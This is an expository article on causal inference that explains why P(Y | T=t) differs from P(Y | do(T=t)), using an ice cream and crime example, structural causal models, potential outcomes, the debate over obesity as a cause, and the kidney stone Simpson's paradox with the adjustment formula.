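# Conditional probabilities and causal effects: why P(Y | T=t) differs from P(Y | do(T=t))

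## Observing a treatment and setting it

The conditional probability P(Y | T=t) is the share of cases with outcome Y among those in which treatment T happened to have the value t. The interventional probability P(Y | do(T=t)) is the share that would have the outcome if someone set the treatment to t in every case. In ordinary speech, "the chance of recovery with the drug" could mean either. The two probabilities often differ, which matters to anyone deciding how to set the treatment.

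The standard illustration uses ice cream sales and violent crime. Suppose a town has 500 hot days and 500 cool days. Ice cream sales are high on 80% of the hot days and 20% of the cool ones. Violent crime is high on 60% of the hot days and 20% of the cool ones, regardless of ice cream sales.

| Kind of day | Days | Days with high crime | Share with high crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, high sales | 400 | 240 | 60% |
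| Hot, low sales | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Cool, high sales | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Cool, low sales | 400 | 80 | 20% |

Crime was high on 260 of the 500 days with high ice cream sales (52%) and on 140 of the 500 days with low sales (28%). Someone who recorded sales and crime but not the weather would find high crime almost twice as common on high-sales days.

Suppose the town council sees the tally and shuts the shops. Sales are now low on all 1,000 days, but 500 of those days are still hot. Crime is high on 300 of the hot days and 100 of the cool days, so the overall rate is 40%, the same as before. A councillor who relied on the tally would have expected 28%. Giving everyone free ice cream, so that sales were high every day, would also leave the rate at 40%, because half the days would still be hot.

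The figures are illustrative, but statistics teachers have long used the story. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) use it to introduce the subject in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their textbook.

### Filtering the days and changing them

In *Statistics and Causal Inference*, Holland (1986) starts with a population of units, such as people, households or plots of land, and takes a probability to be "nothing more nor less than a proportion of units". In the town example, the units are days, the treatment (the variable someone might act on) is sales, and the outcome (the variable people care about) is crime. A treatment need not be medical. Holland requires only that each unit could have had a different one, so a pupil's schooling can be a treatment but the pupil's race cannot.

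A conditional probability is a filter on the population. To get P(high crime | high sales), the clerk throws out the 500 low-sales days and counts what remains. In symbols:

P(Y | T=t) = P(Y and T=t) / P(T=t) = 0.26 / 0.50 = 0.52

Filtering days by sales changes nothing in the town, but it selects for hot weather. Of the days that pass the filter, 80% are hot, compared with half of all days, and crime is more common on hot days.

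An intervention keeps all 1,000 days and changes only how ice cream sales are determined. The council now sets them, so they no longer depend on the weather. In practice, an intervention can easily change something else as well. If the council stopped sales by imposing a curfew, crime might well fall, but because of the curfew rather than the lack of sales.

The causal effect of a treatment is the difference between the interventional probabilities for two of its values, which here is 40% minus 40%, or zero. The gap for a single value of the treatment is the conditional probability minus the interventional one. It is +12 percentage points for high sales (52 minus 40) and −12 for low sales (28 minus 40). The 24-point difference in the clerk's tally (52 minus 28) therefore comes entirely from these gaps.

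P(Y | T=t) is the right quantity for prediction, and P(Y | do(T=t)) is the right one for deciding whether to intervene. *Introduction to Causal Inference* (Spirtes, 2010) describes a hypothetical case in which moderate red wine drinkers have fewer heart attacks only because their social and economic position leads them both to drink moderately and to live healthily. An insurer can use the lower rate to set a moderate drinker's premium, since it only needs to predict heart attacks. An epidemiologist considering strong incentives for all adults to drink a glass or two a day cannot use that rate to predict the effect of the policy. If the incentives work, people from other social and economic positions will also become moderate drinkers, and the heart attack rate among moderate drinkers will change.

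A causal graph puts the reasoning about the town into a picture. It is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly causes, and no loops. The town's graph has two arrows:

sales ← temperature → crime

Temperature affects both ice cream sales and crime. Statisticians call a common cause of treatment and outcome a confounder when it makes the two associated apart from any effect of one on the other. High sales are a sign of heat, and heat increases crime, so learning that sales were high is a reason to expect more crime. Leaving out an arrow from sales to crime means assuming that ice cream has no effect on crime, and the zero effect follows from that assumption. When the council shuts the shops, it also removes the arrow from temperature to sales, because sales are now low in any weather, so nothing connects sales with crime.

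The correct graph is obvious in the ice cream example. The statistician Ronald Fisher proposed a graph of the same shape for smoking and lung cancer, in which a common cause leads people both to smoke and to develop the disease. Hausman (2010) notes in *Interventions and Conditional Probabilities* that, under this hypothesis, lung cancer would be more common among smokers, but stopping people from smoking would not lower the cancer rate. Fisher was wrong, because smoking does cause lung cancer, but counts of smokers and cancer cases alone fit his graph as well as the true one.

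### More data does not shrink the gap

The percentages so far describe the town's days exactly, with no sampling, so the 12-point gap is not sampling error and a larger sample would not remove it.

Sampling error is an additional, separate problem. If the clerk has records for only 100 days, 50 of them with high sales, the share of those 50 with high crime will be somewhere near 52%, and a 95% confidence interval around 52% runs from about 38% to 66%. That range happens to include 40%, the right answer to the council's question. With a million days of records, the interval narrows to between 51.9% and 52.1%. The estimate is then much more precise, but it is still just as wrong as a forecast of what the council can achieve, and 40% is now far outside the interval.

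*Causal diagrams for empirical research* (Pearl, 1995) opens with an example from William Cochran. Researchers want to know how much soil fumigants, which kill eelworms, raise the yield of oats. Farmers insist on choosing which plots to fumigate, and they choose according to how bad the eelworms were last year, which nobody measured. Comparing fumigated with unfumigated plots therefore also compares plots with different eelworm histories. This bias interferes "regardless of sample size", as Pearl puts it, because the farmers would choose among any additional plots in the same way.

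More data does help when treatment is assigned by chance. If the council tossed a coin each morning to decide whether the shops would run high or low sales, the high-sales days would be as hot as the low-sales days, apart from chance differences. Those differences would shrink as the days accumulated, and the clerk's tally would settle at 40% in both columns.

### Why probability notation needed an addition

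Of the 1,000 days in the clerk's tally, 260 had high sales and high crime, 240 had only high sales, 140 had only high crime, and 360 had neither. Everything that ordinary probability notation can express about sales and crime can be calculated from these four counts.

Suppose that in a second town, ice cream affects crime and the weather does not. Crime there is high on 52% of high-sales days and 28% of low-sales days, whether the weather is hot or cool. The clerk's four counts are the same as in the first town, but shutting the shops cuts the rate of high crime to 28% in the second town and leaves it unchanged in the first. Any formula that uses only the four counts has the same value in both towns, so no such formula can give the correct result of shutting the shops in both. The Carnegie Mellon lecture notes *Causal Inference* use the same construction for a theorem that, in general, no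 estimation method using only treatment and outcome can be relied on to approach the causal effect, however large the sample.

If the weather had been recorded, the first town's clerk could compare hot days with hot days and cool days with cool days, a method called adjustment, and arrive at 40%. The clerk would still need to know that heat drives ice cream sales and not the reverse, which can't be learned from the counts of days alone.

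Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, illustrates this with symptoms and diseases. Probability theory can express how often people with a symptom have the disease, P(disease | symptom), and how often people with the disease have the symptom, but it cannot express that symptoms do not cause diseases. We can likewise condition ice cream sales on crime. In the first town, sales are high on 65% of high-crime days (260 of 400), compared with 50% of all days, but this does not imply that more crime would raise sales.

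Pearl credits the geneticist Sewall Wright with the earliest attempt at a remedy. In 1921, Wright combined equations with diagrams whose arrows show which variable affects which. The equations alone were not enough, because anyone can rearrange an equation so that the disease appears to depend on the symptom.

Jerzy Neyman took a different route two years later, in a Polish paper on field trials translated into English as Splawa-Neyman (1990), *On the Application of Probability Theory to Agricultural Experiments*. To compare crop varieties, Neyman imagined an urn for each variety, containing one ball for every plot of the field, marked with the yield that variety would give on that plot. When a plot's ball is drawn from one urn, the balls for that plot disappear from all the others, because only one variety's yield can be observed on each plot. Imbens and Rubin (2015), in *A Brief History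 of the Potential Outcomes Approach to Causal Inference*, date the approach to this paper, which dealt with randomised experiments.

Each label on a ball is a potential outcome, now commonly written Y(t), which is the outcome a given unit would have if its treatment were t. In *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies*, Rubin (1974) considered both treatments assigned at random and treatments that were not. He advised randomising whenever possible and accepting carefully controlled data from other studies as a reasonable and often necessary substitute. Holland regards the 1974 paper as the first to apply these ideas to the study of causation, and adds that Rubin would trace them back to Fisher.

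The conditional probability P(Y | T=t) is the share of units with a good Y(t) among those that received t, while the interventional probability P(Y | do(T=t)) is the share among all units. Holland warns that the two averages "are not the same thing", and they need not be equal. In an example from the lecture notes, four of eight people are healthy whether or not they take vitamins, the other four are unhealthy either way, and only the healthy four take them. Among vitamin takers, 100% are healthy, but if all eight took vitamins, 50% would be. Holland calls the difference in outcomes between takers and non-takers the "prima facie" causal effect. Here it is 100 percentage points, although the average causal effect is zero.

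By Pearl's account in 1995, the economists Robert Strotz and Herman Wold proposed in 1960 that intervening on a variable means wiping out the equation that normally determines it, and James Robins developed a related model in 1986. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines then worked out what this means for causal graphs in *Causation, Prediction, and Search* (1993). Their Manipulation Theorem relates the probabilities after an intervention to those before it. Pearl's 1995 paper introduced a symbol for the operation, either "set(x)" or a small check mark over the x. The later "do(x)" is the most widespread notation, but it has never become universal. Spirtes noted in 2010 that there was still no completely standard notation, and used a double bar instead.

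## What P(Y | do(T=t)) means exactly

When the council shuts the ice cream shops, sales stop depending on the weather, while crime still depends on whatever it did before. A structural causal model puts this description in a form we can calculate with. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) defines such a model as a set of background variables, whose values come from outside the model, a probability distribution over them, and a function for each of the other variables. Each function computes its variable's value from that variable's direct causes and the background variables.

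For the town, let W be the weather, T ice cream sales and Y crime. Each day draws three independent random numbers between 0 and 1, called U_W, U_T and U_Y. The functions are:

- W is hot if U_W is below 0.5, and otherwise cool.
- T is high if U_T is below 0.8 on a hot day or below 0.2 on a cool day, and otherwise low.
- Y is high if U_Y is below 0.6 on a hot day or below 0.2 on a cool day, and otherwise low.

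The background number U_T stands for everything besides the weather that affects sales, such as a school trip or a broken freezer. A day's three numbers determine its weather, sales and crime. For example, a day with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 is hot, with high sales and high crime.

The intervention do(T=low) replaces the second function with the constant "T is low" and leaves the other two functions and the distribution of the background numbers unchanged. The day with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4 is still hot and has high crime, but its sales are now low. On the causal graph, the replacement deletes every arrow into T, because T no longer depends on anything, and keeps the arrows out of T. This is usually called *graph surgery*.

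By the 1940s, economists had the idea of changing one equation in a system and leaving the rest alone. Bareinboim and colleagues trace it to Trygve Haavelmo in 1943. Pearl has credited the link between this idea and graphs to a slide that Peter Spirtes showed at a congress in Uppsala in 1991.

The two probabilities can be far apart, as in a dice game from the same chapter. Someone rolls two dice and reports only their sum and their difference. If the sum is 2, both dice show 1, so P(difference=0 | sum=2) is 1. Under do(sum=2), the person reports a sum of 2 whatever the dice show. The difference is then 0 only when the dice match, so P(difference=0 | do(sum=2)) is 1/6.

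### Striking out one factor

The replacement of a function has a simple counterpart in the probabilities. List the variables so that causes come before their effects. The probability of any full combination of values is then the probability of the first value, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on down the list. If the background variables are independent of one another, a variable's direct causes carry all that the earlier variables can tell about it. Each factor therefore shrinks to P(variable | its direct causes). In the town:

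P(w, t, y) = P(w) × P(t | w) × P(y | w)

The last factor does not mention t because the graph has no arrow from sales to crime.

After do(T=t), the function for T is a constant, so T equals t with probability 1 whatever the weather, and the factor P(t | w) becomes 1. The other factors don't change, because their functions and background variables don't. For any number of variables, the rule is to write the joint distribution as this product, remove the factor for T, and set T=t in the remaining factors. Any combination in which T has another value gets probability 0. Lemberger and Oblin (2020), in *Reconciling Causality and Statistics*, call this rule a "truncated factorization"; it is also called the truncated product formula and the g-formula.

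For the town with its shops shut:

P(w, y | do(T=low)) = P(w) × P(y | w)

P(Y=high | do(T=low)) = (0.5 × 0.6) + (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40

Conditioning on low sales leaves the struck factor in. Only 20% of low-sales days are hot, so the weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.2 and 0.8:

P(Y=high | T=low) = (0.2 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.28

Striking out a factor is the same as dividing by it, so the sum can be calculated from the clerk's tally. The tally has 60 hot days with low sales and high crime. Sales are low on 0.2 of hot days, and 60 / 0.2 is 300. The tally also has 80 cool days with low sales and high crime. Sales are low on 0.8 of cool days, and 80 / 0.8 is 100. If sales were set low every day, crime would therefore be high on 400 days in 1,000, or 40%. The division fails if sales are never low on hot days, because the tally then has no data on crime on such days.

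If sales did affect crime, the last factor would be P(y | w, t), and summing over the weather would give the adjustment formula.

The product form requires the background variables to be independent. In the dice game, a graph with only the sum and the difference violates this condition, because both depend on the same two dice. Adding the dice to the graph as variables fixes the problem, and the rule then gives 1/6. If the shared cause was not recorded, the formula still holds, but the data may not contain the probabilities needed to compute it.

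### The same quantity as a potential outcome

Setting T to t in the model also defines the potential outcome Y(t) for each unit. A unit is one complete set of background values, which in the town is a day with its three numbers. Y(t) is the value Y takes for that unit when t replaces the function for T and the background values stay the same. On the day with 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, Y(low) and Y(high) are both "high crime".

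The interventional probability adds up the probability of every unit for which this calculation gives y. Hence

P(Y=y | do(T=t)) = P(Y(t)=y)

by construction, and the choice between the two notations is a matter of convenience.

The conditional probability fits the same scheme. Take a unit whose treatment is t anyway. Replacing its treatment function with the constant t changes nothing for that unit, so its observed outcome is Y(t). Statisticians call this property consistency. It follows that

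P(Y=y | T=t) = P(Y(t)=y | T=t)

and that the gap is P(Y(t)=y | T=t) minus P(Y(t)=y). The gap is zero when the units that happened to receive t would, if given t, do just as well on average as the population as a whole.

Bareinboim and colleagues have a made-up drug example in which several easily confused quantities all come out differently. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Resistant patients always survive with the drug, and 70% of them survive without it. The other patients always die with the drug, and 30% of them survive without it. Doctors know nothing about resistance. They prescribe the drug to 90% of patients with high blood pressure and 10% of those without it, and in this population only resistant patients ever have high blood pressure (95% of them do). For 10,000 patients, the model implies:

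| Patients | Number | Of whom resistant | Survival if all take the drug | Survival if none do | Effect of the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 2,900 | 2,150 | 74% | 60% | +14 points |
| Did not take it | 7,100 | 350 | 5% | 32% | −27 points |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 2,500 | 25% | 40% | −15 points |

Hospital records would show 74% survival among patients who took the drug and 32% among those who did not, a difference of 42 points in the drug's favour. But the drug's causal effect is a 15-point drop in survival, from 40% if no one were given it to 25% if everyone were.

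The effect on the treated is the average effect among those who took the drug, a gain of 14 points. It can be positive while the average effect in the whole population is −15 because, under the doctors' rule, the drug happens to go mostly to people it helps. An official deciding whether to withdraw the drug from its current users needs the +14, and one considering giving it to the whole population needs the −15. In the town example, the two effects are equal because ice cream has no effect on any day's crime.

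We can't use either average to answer a question about one person, such as whether the drug would have saved a patient who went untreated and died. In the model, 4,830 patients in 10,000 went untreated and died, and only 105 of them were resistant, so the probability that the drug would have saved such a patient is about 2%. Calculating this requires two versions of the model at once, one in which the patient went untreated and one in which the same patient took the drug.

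A trial cannot supply the figure, even in principle. If researchers randomly assigned the drug in a very large sample, 25% of patients would survive with it and 40% without it. In the model, these rates arise because the drug saves 7.5% of patients and kills 22.5%, but they would be the same if it saved nobody and killed 15%. Each patient shows only one potential outcome, so the trial can measure the share who survive under each treatment but not the share who would survive only with the drug or only without it.

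### Changing obesity by diet, exercise or surgery

The definition so far assumes that it makes sense to set T to t, and that the means of doing so do not matter. These assumptions hold well enough for shutting shops, but they are harder to defend for body weight. Epidemiologists have argued about body weight since 2008, when Miguel Hernán and S. L. Taubman of Harvard objected to studies of how many deaths obesity causes. Such studies usually measure obesity by body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. Hernán and Taubman argued as follows.

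1. To say what would happen at a BMI of 20, each person must have one definite outcome at a BMI of 20, and it must match what happens to those whose BMI really is 20. This is the consistency condition again.
2. A person can reach a BMI of 20 in different ways, for example by exercise, diet or liposuction.
3. The risk of death may depend on the way chosen, even for the same person at the same BMI.
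4. Observational studies record people's BMI and not how they came by it.
5. The outcome "at a BMI of 20" is therefore too vague to define a causal effect, and so is any comparison that uses it.

Vandenbroucke, Broadbent and Pearce (2016) reject the conclusion but illustrate it with invented numbers in *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology*. On this view, we can't say that obesity causes 100,000 deaths a year, only that exercise would prevent 100,000 deaths among obese people, diet 50,000, and liposuction none. Hernán's practical objection to the single figure is that policy makers "will be unable to translate it into effective interventions".

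Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, accepts that diet and exercise may lead to different death rates but argues that do(obesity=x) is still unambiguous. The operator means the smallest hypothetical change that sets obesity to x, leaving diet, exercise and the body's response to obesity unchanged. Changing people's diet is a different intervention, do(diet=z), with its own probabilities. A study that changes diet and then compares people by their resulting weight estimates P(death | do(diet=z), obesity=x), which is a legitimate quantity but not the effect of obesity.

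Pearl also denies that consistency is an assumption a study could violate. In a structural causal model it is a theorem, because setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing. He thinks it looks like an assumption only to those who confuse the state (being at x) with the means used to bring it about.

Some object that no one can carry out the minimal change. Pearl replies with the example of tyre pressure, which changes only if someone alters the amount of gas, the volume or the temperature, and each of these has side effects. It still makes sense to talk about how tyre pressure affects the bumpiness of a ride. Blood pressure also cannot be changed without side effects, yet doctors measure it because they take it to have effects.

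The consistency theorem is correct, but it applies within a model that already has a function from obesity to death. Hernán and Taubman doubt that the world contains such a function when "obesity" means a single number like BMI, and no theorem about models can settle that. Dong gives a clearer example in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*. Total cholesterol is mostly the sum of low-density lipoprotein (LDL), which promotes heart disease, and high-density lipoprotein (HDL), which protects against it. A total of 200 might be 150 LDL and 50 HDL, or 120 and 80, with different risks. Even an experimenter with unlimited power who changed nothing else would have to choose a mixture, so "set total cholesterol to 200" doesn't determine the risk of heart disease.

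Dong distinguishes this problem from one in which the effect is well defined but the available ways of changing the variable also have other effects. The solution in the cholesterol case is to replace the variable with its components. When side effects are the problem, researchers can keep the variable and look for a way to account for them. They must do this, for example, when they treat a trial of a drug that lowers lipoprotein(a), a cholesterol-carrying particle in the blood, as a test of lowering lipoprotein(a) itself.

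Obesity may have both problems. Pearl concedes that BMI is a coarse proxy and that a list of several bodily factors would describe obesity better. His defence of do(obesity=x) is convincing if that list is full enough, but Hernán and Taubman's objection still largely applies to studies that record only BMI.

Vandenbroucke and colleagues also argue that the same objection applies to the interventions that Hernán and Taubman find acceptable. An hour of strenuous exercise a day could mean running, cycling or boxing, which may affect mortality differently, so exercise is as vague as obesity. Specifying running raises the question of whether sprinting differs from middle-distance running, then whether 100 metres differs from 200, and so on indefinitely. They add that the means sometimes hardly matter. Diuretics and calcium channel blockers lower blood pressure by different mechanisms, but the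 benefit is largely the same.

The usual answer to the regress is that interventions need to be specified only until the remaining differences stop affecting the outcome much. In Dong's description, the consistency requirement is that different versions of setting T to t must lead to a *sufficiently* unique distribution of Y. The blood pressure case is then no counterexample, because the drugs meet this requirement. But researchers often cannot know beforehand which differences matter, as Vandenbroucke and colleagues point out, so they cannot be required to identify those differences before asking the question. The requirement is more useful as a reason to look again when two ways of changing T give different results.

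A related dispute is whether causes must be things people can change. Vandenbroucke and colleagues accuse the school they criticise of admitting only such causes, and they object that what people can change varies over time. High cholesterol, for example, caused heart disease before statins existed to lower it. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele and co-authors replied that they required only that interventions be well defined, not that anyone could carry them out. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors' Reply to* VanderWeele and other correspondents, accepted that the approach does not logically require feasible interventions, but said that its teaching examples nearly always use them. They also asked what makes an intervention well defined.

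In answer, VanderWeele has since proposed that the state of the universe and the laws of nature must together fix the outcome. He is unsure whether the weather meets this condition. For yesterday's temperature in a town to have been different, the wind, the air pressure and the temperature in nearby towns might have had to differ too. Pearl's do(temperature=x) changes only the town's temperature and holds the others at their actual values. This yields a definite result in the model, but for a combination of conditions that may never occur.

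An intervention on race is even harder to define. Holland's definition of a treatment excludes race, while Pearl counts race as a cause because discrimination depends on it. Dong thinks Pearl treats race too much like a biological trait such as obesity. People disagree on whether race is a matter of ancestry, upbringing, social position or some mixture, so they will also disagree on what an intervention on race would have to change.

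### Interventions with side effects

Most real policies do more than set one variable. *The Effects of Interventions* makes explicit the assumption behind do(T=t) that assigning a treatment affects later variables only through the treatment itself. A drug that doctors force on patients despite their religious objections might affect recovery differently from the same drug taken willingly. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright objects to the operator in general on these grounds. She argues that policy makers want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy, including the changes nobody foresees, whereas do(T=t) describes an idealised change that they will never make.

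Pearl's first reply is that the formula can handle compound policies, provided the model includes their parts. Suppose the council enforces the closure of the ice cream shops with a curfew, and the curfew halves crime on hot and cool days alike. The policy is then do(T=low, curfew=on). With the factors for both variables removed, the rate of high crime is (0.5 × 0.3) + (0.5 × 0.1), or 20%. The closure alone, do(T=low), still gives 40%. The notation distinguishes the two policies, but it can't account for a side effect that the model leaves out.

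He also argues that the idealised quantity P(cancer | do(smoking)) is worth knowing, even though laws can stop cigarette advertising but not smoking itself. It reflects biology and so carries over from one country to another, whereas people's response to advertising does not. It also helps to predict the results of taxes, school programmes and advertising bans, which can reduce cancer by reducing smoking only if smoking affects cancer.

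The philosopher James Woodward has tried to say which actual changes qualify as interventions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives four conditions that a change I must meet to count as an intervention on T with respect to an outcome Y:

- I is the only cause of T, so that T's usual causes no longer affect it.
- I does not cause Y by any route that bypasses T.
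- Nothing that causes I also affects Y by a route that bypasses T.
- I leaves the other causes of Y at the values they already had, apart from those that lie on the path from I through T to Y.

A coin flip that decides each morning whether the shops sell a lot or a little meets all four conditions. The curfew breaks the second condition. So does giving patients a useless drug in a trial without a placebo, if they recover because they believe in it. The third condition rules out an experimenter who checks the atmospheric pressure before choosing where to set a barometer's needle, because the needle would then still predict storms without causing them. That experimenter may be acting freely, which is why Woodward does not define an intervention as a free human act. An earthquake could be an intervention if it met the four conditions.

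Woodward has two objections to Pearl's version of an intervention. The first is that using it to explain causation is circular. Pearl's intervention on T leaves every other mechanism intact, including any mechanism that connects T to Y. Saying that "T causes Y" means Y would change under such an intervention therefore assumes the connection it is meant to explain. Woodward's conditions refer to the causes of T, the routes that bypass T and the other causes of Y, but not to whether T affects Y.

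This circularity is a problem for Pearl only if the operator is supposed to explain what causation is. Pearl starts from causal mechanisms and uses the operator to calculate with them, and the circularity doesn't affect that use. Woodward's conditions also use causal terms. He accepts that they cannot reduce causation to something else, but an experimenter can use them to learn about one causal relation from knowledge of others.

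The other complaint is that P(Y | do(T=t)) measures more than the contribution of T. If Y = aT + U, setting T to t gives Y = at + U, which also includes the contribution of U. In the town, P(high crime | do(sales=low)) is 40% although sales contribute nothing. Woodward would therefore reserve the word "effect" for a difference between two settings, a(t − t′), in which U cancels out. Bareinboim and colleagues define the average effect in the same way. When the equation is not a simple sum, the difference itself depends on U. In the drug example, it is positive for resistant patients and negative for the rest.

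Researchers can often learn about causal effects from a change that fails one of the conditions. For example, a subsidy that raises ice cream sales breaks the first condition if sales still depend on the weather, but economists routinely use such changes as evidence.

### A variable for the regime

*Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (Dawid, 2020) adds a variable F_T that records how the treatment came about. For a drug, F_T is 1 if someone imposes the drug, 0 if someone imposes the alternative, and ∅ ("idle") if the treatment arises as it normally would. F_T has no probability distribution because the decision maker chooses it. Conditional probabilities come from the idle regime, and interventional ones from the other two. This approach uses neither potential outcomes nor a causal reading of a graph's arrows.

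The observational data answer the decision maker's question directly if

Y ⊥ F_T | T

which means that Y is independent of F_T given T. In words, once the treatment is known, it makes no difference to the outcome whether it arose by itself or someone imposed it. This is the condition for the gap to be zero, stated as an assumption that a researcher has to defend. The town fails it. Among low-sales days, crime is high on 28% in the idle regime and on 40% when the council has imposed low sales.

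Two weaker assumptions do hold there. The distribution of weather is the same in every regime, and crime depends on sales and weather in the same way in every regime. Together they give the same sum as the truncated factorisation, with every number taken from the idle regime, so the result is again 40%. Dawid argues that these two assumptions are the problem's whole causal content, and he warns against drawing any further causal conclusion from the direction of an arrow.

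Dawid regards splitting Y into Y(0) and Y(1) as unnecessary, and he objects to calling the results "counterfactual". When a person with a headache is still deciding whether to take aspirin, neither outcome contradicts any fact. Dawid calls the two distributions hypothetical and says the decision requires nothing more. Whether the drug would have saved a patient who has already died is a properly counterfactual question, and Dawid has long been sceptical of such questions.

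Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, finds Dawid's framework compatible in many respects with ordinary causal graphs. Dawid (2022) responds in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, which has the same main title as his original paper. He says Pearl misunderstood the original paper because he is attached to graphs without the regime variable. Pearl pioneered regime variables in 1993, and Dawid finds it hard to see why he dropped them.

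*Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) identifies a gap in Dawid's proofs for problems with several treatments. Some steps do not follow if an early decision limits later ones, as when choosing surgery now rules out certain drugs next month. His conclusion still holds when the choices are unconstrained. It also holds under constraints if, from any permitted set of interventions, one can return the treatments to "idle" one at a time without passing through a forbidden combination.

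Dawid's scheme also affects the argument about obesity. For him a cause is something that an agent could in principle manipulate from outside, and each value of F_T stands for a way of doing so. "Impose a BMI of 20" does not yet specify an action, so a researcher would have to say which regime is meant, such as a diet, an exercise programme or an operation, and would treat weight as one of its results. This is close to what Hernán and Taubman asked for. The drawback, which Pearl named, is that the researcher gets a separate answer for each regime and no single number for the effect of obesity on the body.

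## How a confounder separates the two probabilities

In the town, ice cream has no effect on crime, and the weather accounts for the whole difference in the clerk's tally. More often the treatment has some effect, and a confounder can make that effect look smaller, larger or reversed. Records from a group of London hospitals are the standard example of a reversal.

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy*, compared several ways of removing kidney stones, including open surgery (treatment A) and percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which the surgeon takes the stone out with a telescopic instrument through a small cut. A treatment counted as a success if, three months later, the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm. A succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78.0%) and B in 289 of 350 (82.6%).

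In 1994, Steven Julious and Mark Mullee went back to these patients in the *British Medical Journal* and divided them by the size of their stones:

| Stones | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) |

A did better on both small and large stones, but worse overall. Statisticians call this Simpson's reversal or Simpson's paradox, after Edward Simpson's 1951 article. Greenland, Robins and Pearl (1999) point out in *Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* that earlier authors had discussed it, including Udny Yule in 1903.

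Each treatment's overall success rate is a weighted average of its rates for small and large stones, and large stones are harder to treat. Of the patients who had A, 75% had large stones, which pulls A's average down towards its large-stone rate of 73.0%. Only 23% of the patients who had B had large stones, so B's average stays close to its small-stone rate of 86.7%. Bottou (2018), in *Confounding*, explains that this imbalance arose because doctors tried to avoid open surgery and its complications except for patients with very large stones.

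Whether to use the divided rows or the combined row depends on facts outside the table. *The Effects of Interventions* uses the same counts in an example about a drug, with patients divided by sex, and the divided rows are right there too. In a companion example, the patients are grouped by blood pressure at the end of the study, which the drug has changed, so the combined row is right. For the kidney stones, the divided rows are right because the stones had their size before anyone chose a treatment, and the size influenced the choice.

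### The adjustment formula

Of the 700 patients, 357 had small stones and 343 had large ones. If all of them had been given treatment A, and its success rate had stayed at 93.1% for small stones and 73.0% for large ones, we would expect about 332.4 successes among the small cases and 250.4 among the large, or 83.3% overall. The same calculation for B gives 77.9%. A's success rate would therefore be 5.4 percentage points higher than B's, whereas in the records it is 4.6 points lower.

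The general rule takes three steps, with Z for the confounder, here stone size.

1. Under the intervention, as under any circumstances, the overall success rate is the average of the rates in each group: P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | do(t), z) P(z | do(t)), with the sum running over the values z.
2. Choosing a treatment does not change the stone a patient already has, so P(z | do(t)) = P(z).
3. Among patients with stones of the same size, those who happened to get t did as well on it as the others would have done, so P(y | do(t), z) = P(y | t, z).

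Putting steps 2 and 3 into step 1 gives the adjustment formula:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | t, z) P(z)

The truncated factorisation leads to the same result. Everything on the right-hand side comes from observed data. For the two treatments:

P(success | do(A)) = (0.931 × 0.51) + (0.730 × 0.49) = 0.833

P(success | do(B)) = (0.867 × 0.51) + (0.688 × 0.49) = 0.779

*The Effects of Interventions* gives 78.2% for B, and therefore an effect of 5.0 points, because it rounds the rates before multiplying. The exact counts give 77.9% and 5.4 points.

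Step 3 is the one that can fail, because it assumes that once we know the stone size, the choice of treatment carries no further information about how a patient would do on either treatment. In potential-outcomes notation, Y(t) is independent of T given Z. Researchers have called this condition ignorability, exchangeability, "no unmeasured confounding" and selection on observables (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013, *On the definition of a confounder*). If anything besides stone size influenced both the choice of treatment and the result, then 83.3% and 77.9% are not the interventional probabilities.

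The conditional probability is an average of the same success rates with different weights:

P(y | t) = Σ P(y | t, z) P(z | t)

P(Y | T=t) weights each group by its share among those who received t, while P(Y | do(T=t)) weights each group by its share of the whole population. For treatment A, the small-stone rate gets a weight of 0.249 in the records and 0.51 under the intervention. Random assignment makes the two sets of weights equal, apart from chance, because it leaves P(z | t) equal to P(z) for every variable Z that precedes the treatment, including unmeasured ones.

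### The size and direction of the gap

Because the two probabilities differ only in their weights, we can write the gap between them as a single expression. By Bayes' rule, P(z | t) = P(z) P(t | z) / P(t). Substituting this into the conditional probability gives

P(y | t) = Σ P(y | t, z) P(t | z) P(z) / P(t)

The sum is the population average of a product, P(y | t, Z) × P(t | Z). The interventional probability is the average of P(y | t, Z) alone, and P(t) is the average of P(t | Z) alone. The average of a product minus the product of the averages is a covariance, so

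gap = P(y | t) − P(y | do(t)) = Cov(P(y | t, Z), P(t | Z)) / P(t)

Of all 700 patients, 273 received treatment A and recovered, so the average of the product is 0.39. The product of the averages is 0.8325 × 0.5, or 0.4163. The covariance is therefore −0.0263, and dividing it by P(A) = 0.5 gives a gap of −5.3 percentage points, which matches 78.0 minus 83.3. The gap for B is +4.7 percentage points.

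When the confounder has only two values, the covariance is the product of four numbers: the shares of the two groups, their difference in outcome, and their difference in how often they get the treatment. For A this is 0.51 × 0.49 × 0.201 × (−0.523). The product is negative because doctors gave A to 24% of patients with small stones and 77% of those with large ones, although A works better on small stones. In general, the conditional probability is too high if the treatment goes mostly to cases that do well on it and too low if it goes mostly to cases that do badly. For high sales in the town, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 0.12, the 12-point gap found earlier.

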